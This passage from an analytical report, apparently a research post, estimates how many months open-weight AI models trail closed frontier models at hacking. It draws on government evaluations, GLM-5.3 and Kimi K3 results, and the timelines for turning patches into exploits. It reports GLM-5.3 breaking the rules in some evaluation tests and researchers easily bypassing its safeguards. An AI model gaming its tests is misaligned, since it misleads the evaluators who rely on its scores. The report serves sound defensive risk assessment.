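AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task on course. An attacker might fix the second problem with better software around the model.

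The true lag may be somewhat shorter than these figures, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Its token limit seems to matter less here, because the open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI raised it to 50 million. The results cover only hacking, so we can't infer the lag in biology from them.

Open-weight models are cheaper on short tasks as well as on ranges. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who needs only that level of skill could attempt about 45 times as many attacks with V4-Pro as with Opus 4.5 for the same money.

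### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

AISI matched open-weight models with closed ones from before the April jump, and said it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. The evidence from Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is mixed.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but took full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on 20.

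Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. The researchers could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

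| Milestone | Closed model | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's level on short tasks | February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5's progress on The Last Ones | November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| First complete run of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Exploit writing near Mythos Preview's level | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Just under 5 months |

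The third row makes K3 look more advanced than it was. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps without finishing any of its ten runs, and one success in ten could easily be luck. By average steps, K3 was five to six months behind.

The last row relies mainly on Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in open ones being seen as risky. But CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On a broader measure, GLM-5.3 probably hasn't matched Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Some of GLM-5.3's test results may also be too high, since Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it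 broke the rules in some of Irregular's tests.

K3's failure to take full control on ExploitBench would have been a poor basis for planning, because an open-weight model with exploit-writing ability close to Mythos Preview's was due for release about six weeks after K3's launch.

### How long fixing a flaw takes

For exploit writing, the access delay gave defenders just under five months.

Anthropic used this time to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the programme found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but fixing them has been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. In November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and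 listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

Only about 4% of those flaws were marked as fixed seven months after Mythos Preview's release. The true share may be higher, because some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Large projects can also work much faster. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

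Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is before users have installed the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model built a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

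Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took 12 to 48 hours, though preparing and testing the setup cost more than $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Ament and colleagues reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about the same in total but failed.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If the next update contains the fix, an attacker who starts on release day and needs 48 hours has five days to use the exploit, plus however long users take to install the update. An attacker who needs 12 hours has six and a half days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster.

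The access delay gives defenders a chance to remove old flaws before attackers have the model. After it ends, each new fix can start a race between attackers and defenders that lasts only days, and many organisations install fixes far too slowly to keep up. Martin reports that the NCSC found even attackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have patches. Some organisations also keep using systems that no longer receive patches.

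National defences take even longer. The UK government previewed Cyber Shield, a planned network of defensive AI agents, in July. Almost four months later, in November, the NCSC's annual report set out £60 million for its first phase.

### What the official warnings asked for

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that models capable of serious cyber harm were "months away" from public availability (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*).

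The forecast was right, since GLM-5.3's weights were due 67 days later. But the joint warning came 76 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so an organisation that waited for it had lost more than half of the 143-day access delay.

The agencies' advice suits a short deadline. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* tells organisations to find out which of their systems can be reached from the internet and keep that number small. Taking an old login page off the internet, for example, protects it even from flaws nobody has found yet. The guidance also tells organisations to watch for unusual activity and plan their response, on the assumption that attackers will get in.

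The UK's NCSC issued a stronger warning on 1 December, after two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency called the result a significant step up and asked organisations to reassess their risk, reduce their exposure to the internet and patch within hours. Zero Energy effectively started the models inside the network, so it didn't measure the earlier stage of an attack that reducing exposure addresses.

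Defenders can use AI too, but perhaps not as quickly. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems, but says they will need investment and clear direction to use that advantage.

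### Did the lag cause the autumn's attacks?

In September and early November, officials said they had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws companies were fixing. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Both statements can be true, because attacks could have risen a lot but less than the number of fixes. Investigators also often learn of attacks after a delay.

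GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, which fits the measured lag of four to seven months. Counted from Mythos Preview, that lag would end between early August and early November.

The kind of attack fits less well with GLM-5.3 being the main cause. If its skill at writing exploits were behind the rise, we would expect more attacks using newly written exploits. The NCSC said the attacks weren't novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Routine attacks can be done with less capable models, so GLM-5.2 or an even older model may already have been good enough. In that case, the timing of the rise might reflect how long criminals took to build tools around models they already had.

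Resold access to closed models is another explanation. The NCSC found that some attackers had bought such access illicitly, so they didn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Developers can still close those accounts if they find them. The many published fixes may also have shown attackers where to look, and investigators may have become better at noticing when attackers use AI.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that came to light that month. Defenders also find and disclose flaws, so disclosures alone don't measure harm. Earlier that autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. By 30 October Lambert still mostly held this view, but was nervous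 about it and thought "fine" might understate the expense and disruption of adapting.

I think open-weight models probably contributed to the rise, since the NCSC found attackers using them. But we can't tell from the dates alone how much GLM-5.3 added to it. Investigators could help settle this by publishing which models attackers used and when they started using them.

### Why the hardest tasks may have a different lag

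An average lag can hide large differences between tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on ranges. Import AI (2026) suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well to new problems than closed ones.

K3 showed a similar pattern in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but it solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges, which involve real systems. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to missing security knowledge.

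The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. Some US officials accuse Moonshot of *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Closed models' filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained this way would see few examples of that skill. This explanation doesn't seem to apply to every open-weight model, however. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's general ability matched that of a closed model from six months earlier, while its hacking ability matched that of one from four months earlier.

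A weakness at long attacks can add months to the lag. Suppose an open-weight model is five months behind in general ability and another four ECI points weaker at long attacks. At 14 points a year, those four points add 3.4 months, so the total lag is more than eight months.

If the four-to-seven-month lag is counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September 2026, open-weight models would be able to solve Zero Energy between early January and early April 2027. That would leave one to four months after the NCSC's December warning. If the extra weakness in the example applied, the later date would move to mid-July. Organisations should still prepare for January where they can, because AISI hasn't yet tested an open-weight model on Zero Energy, and GLM-5.3 followed K3 by only a few weeks.
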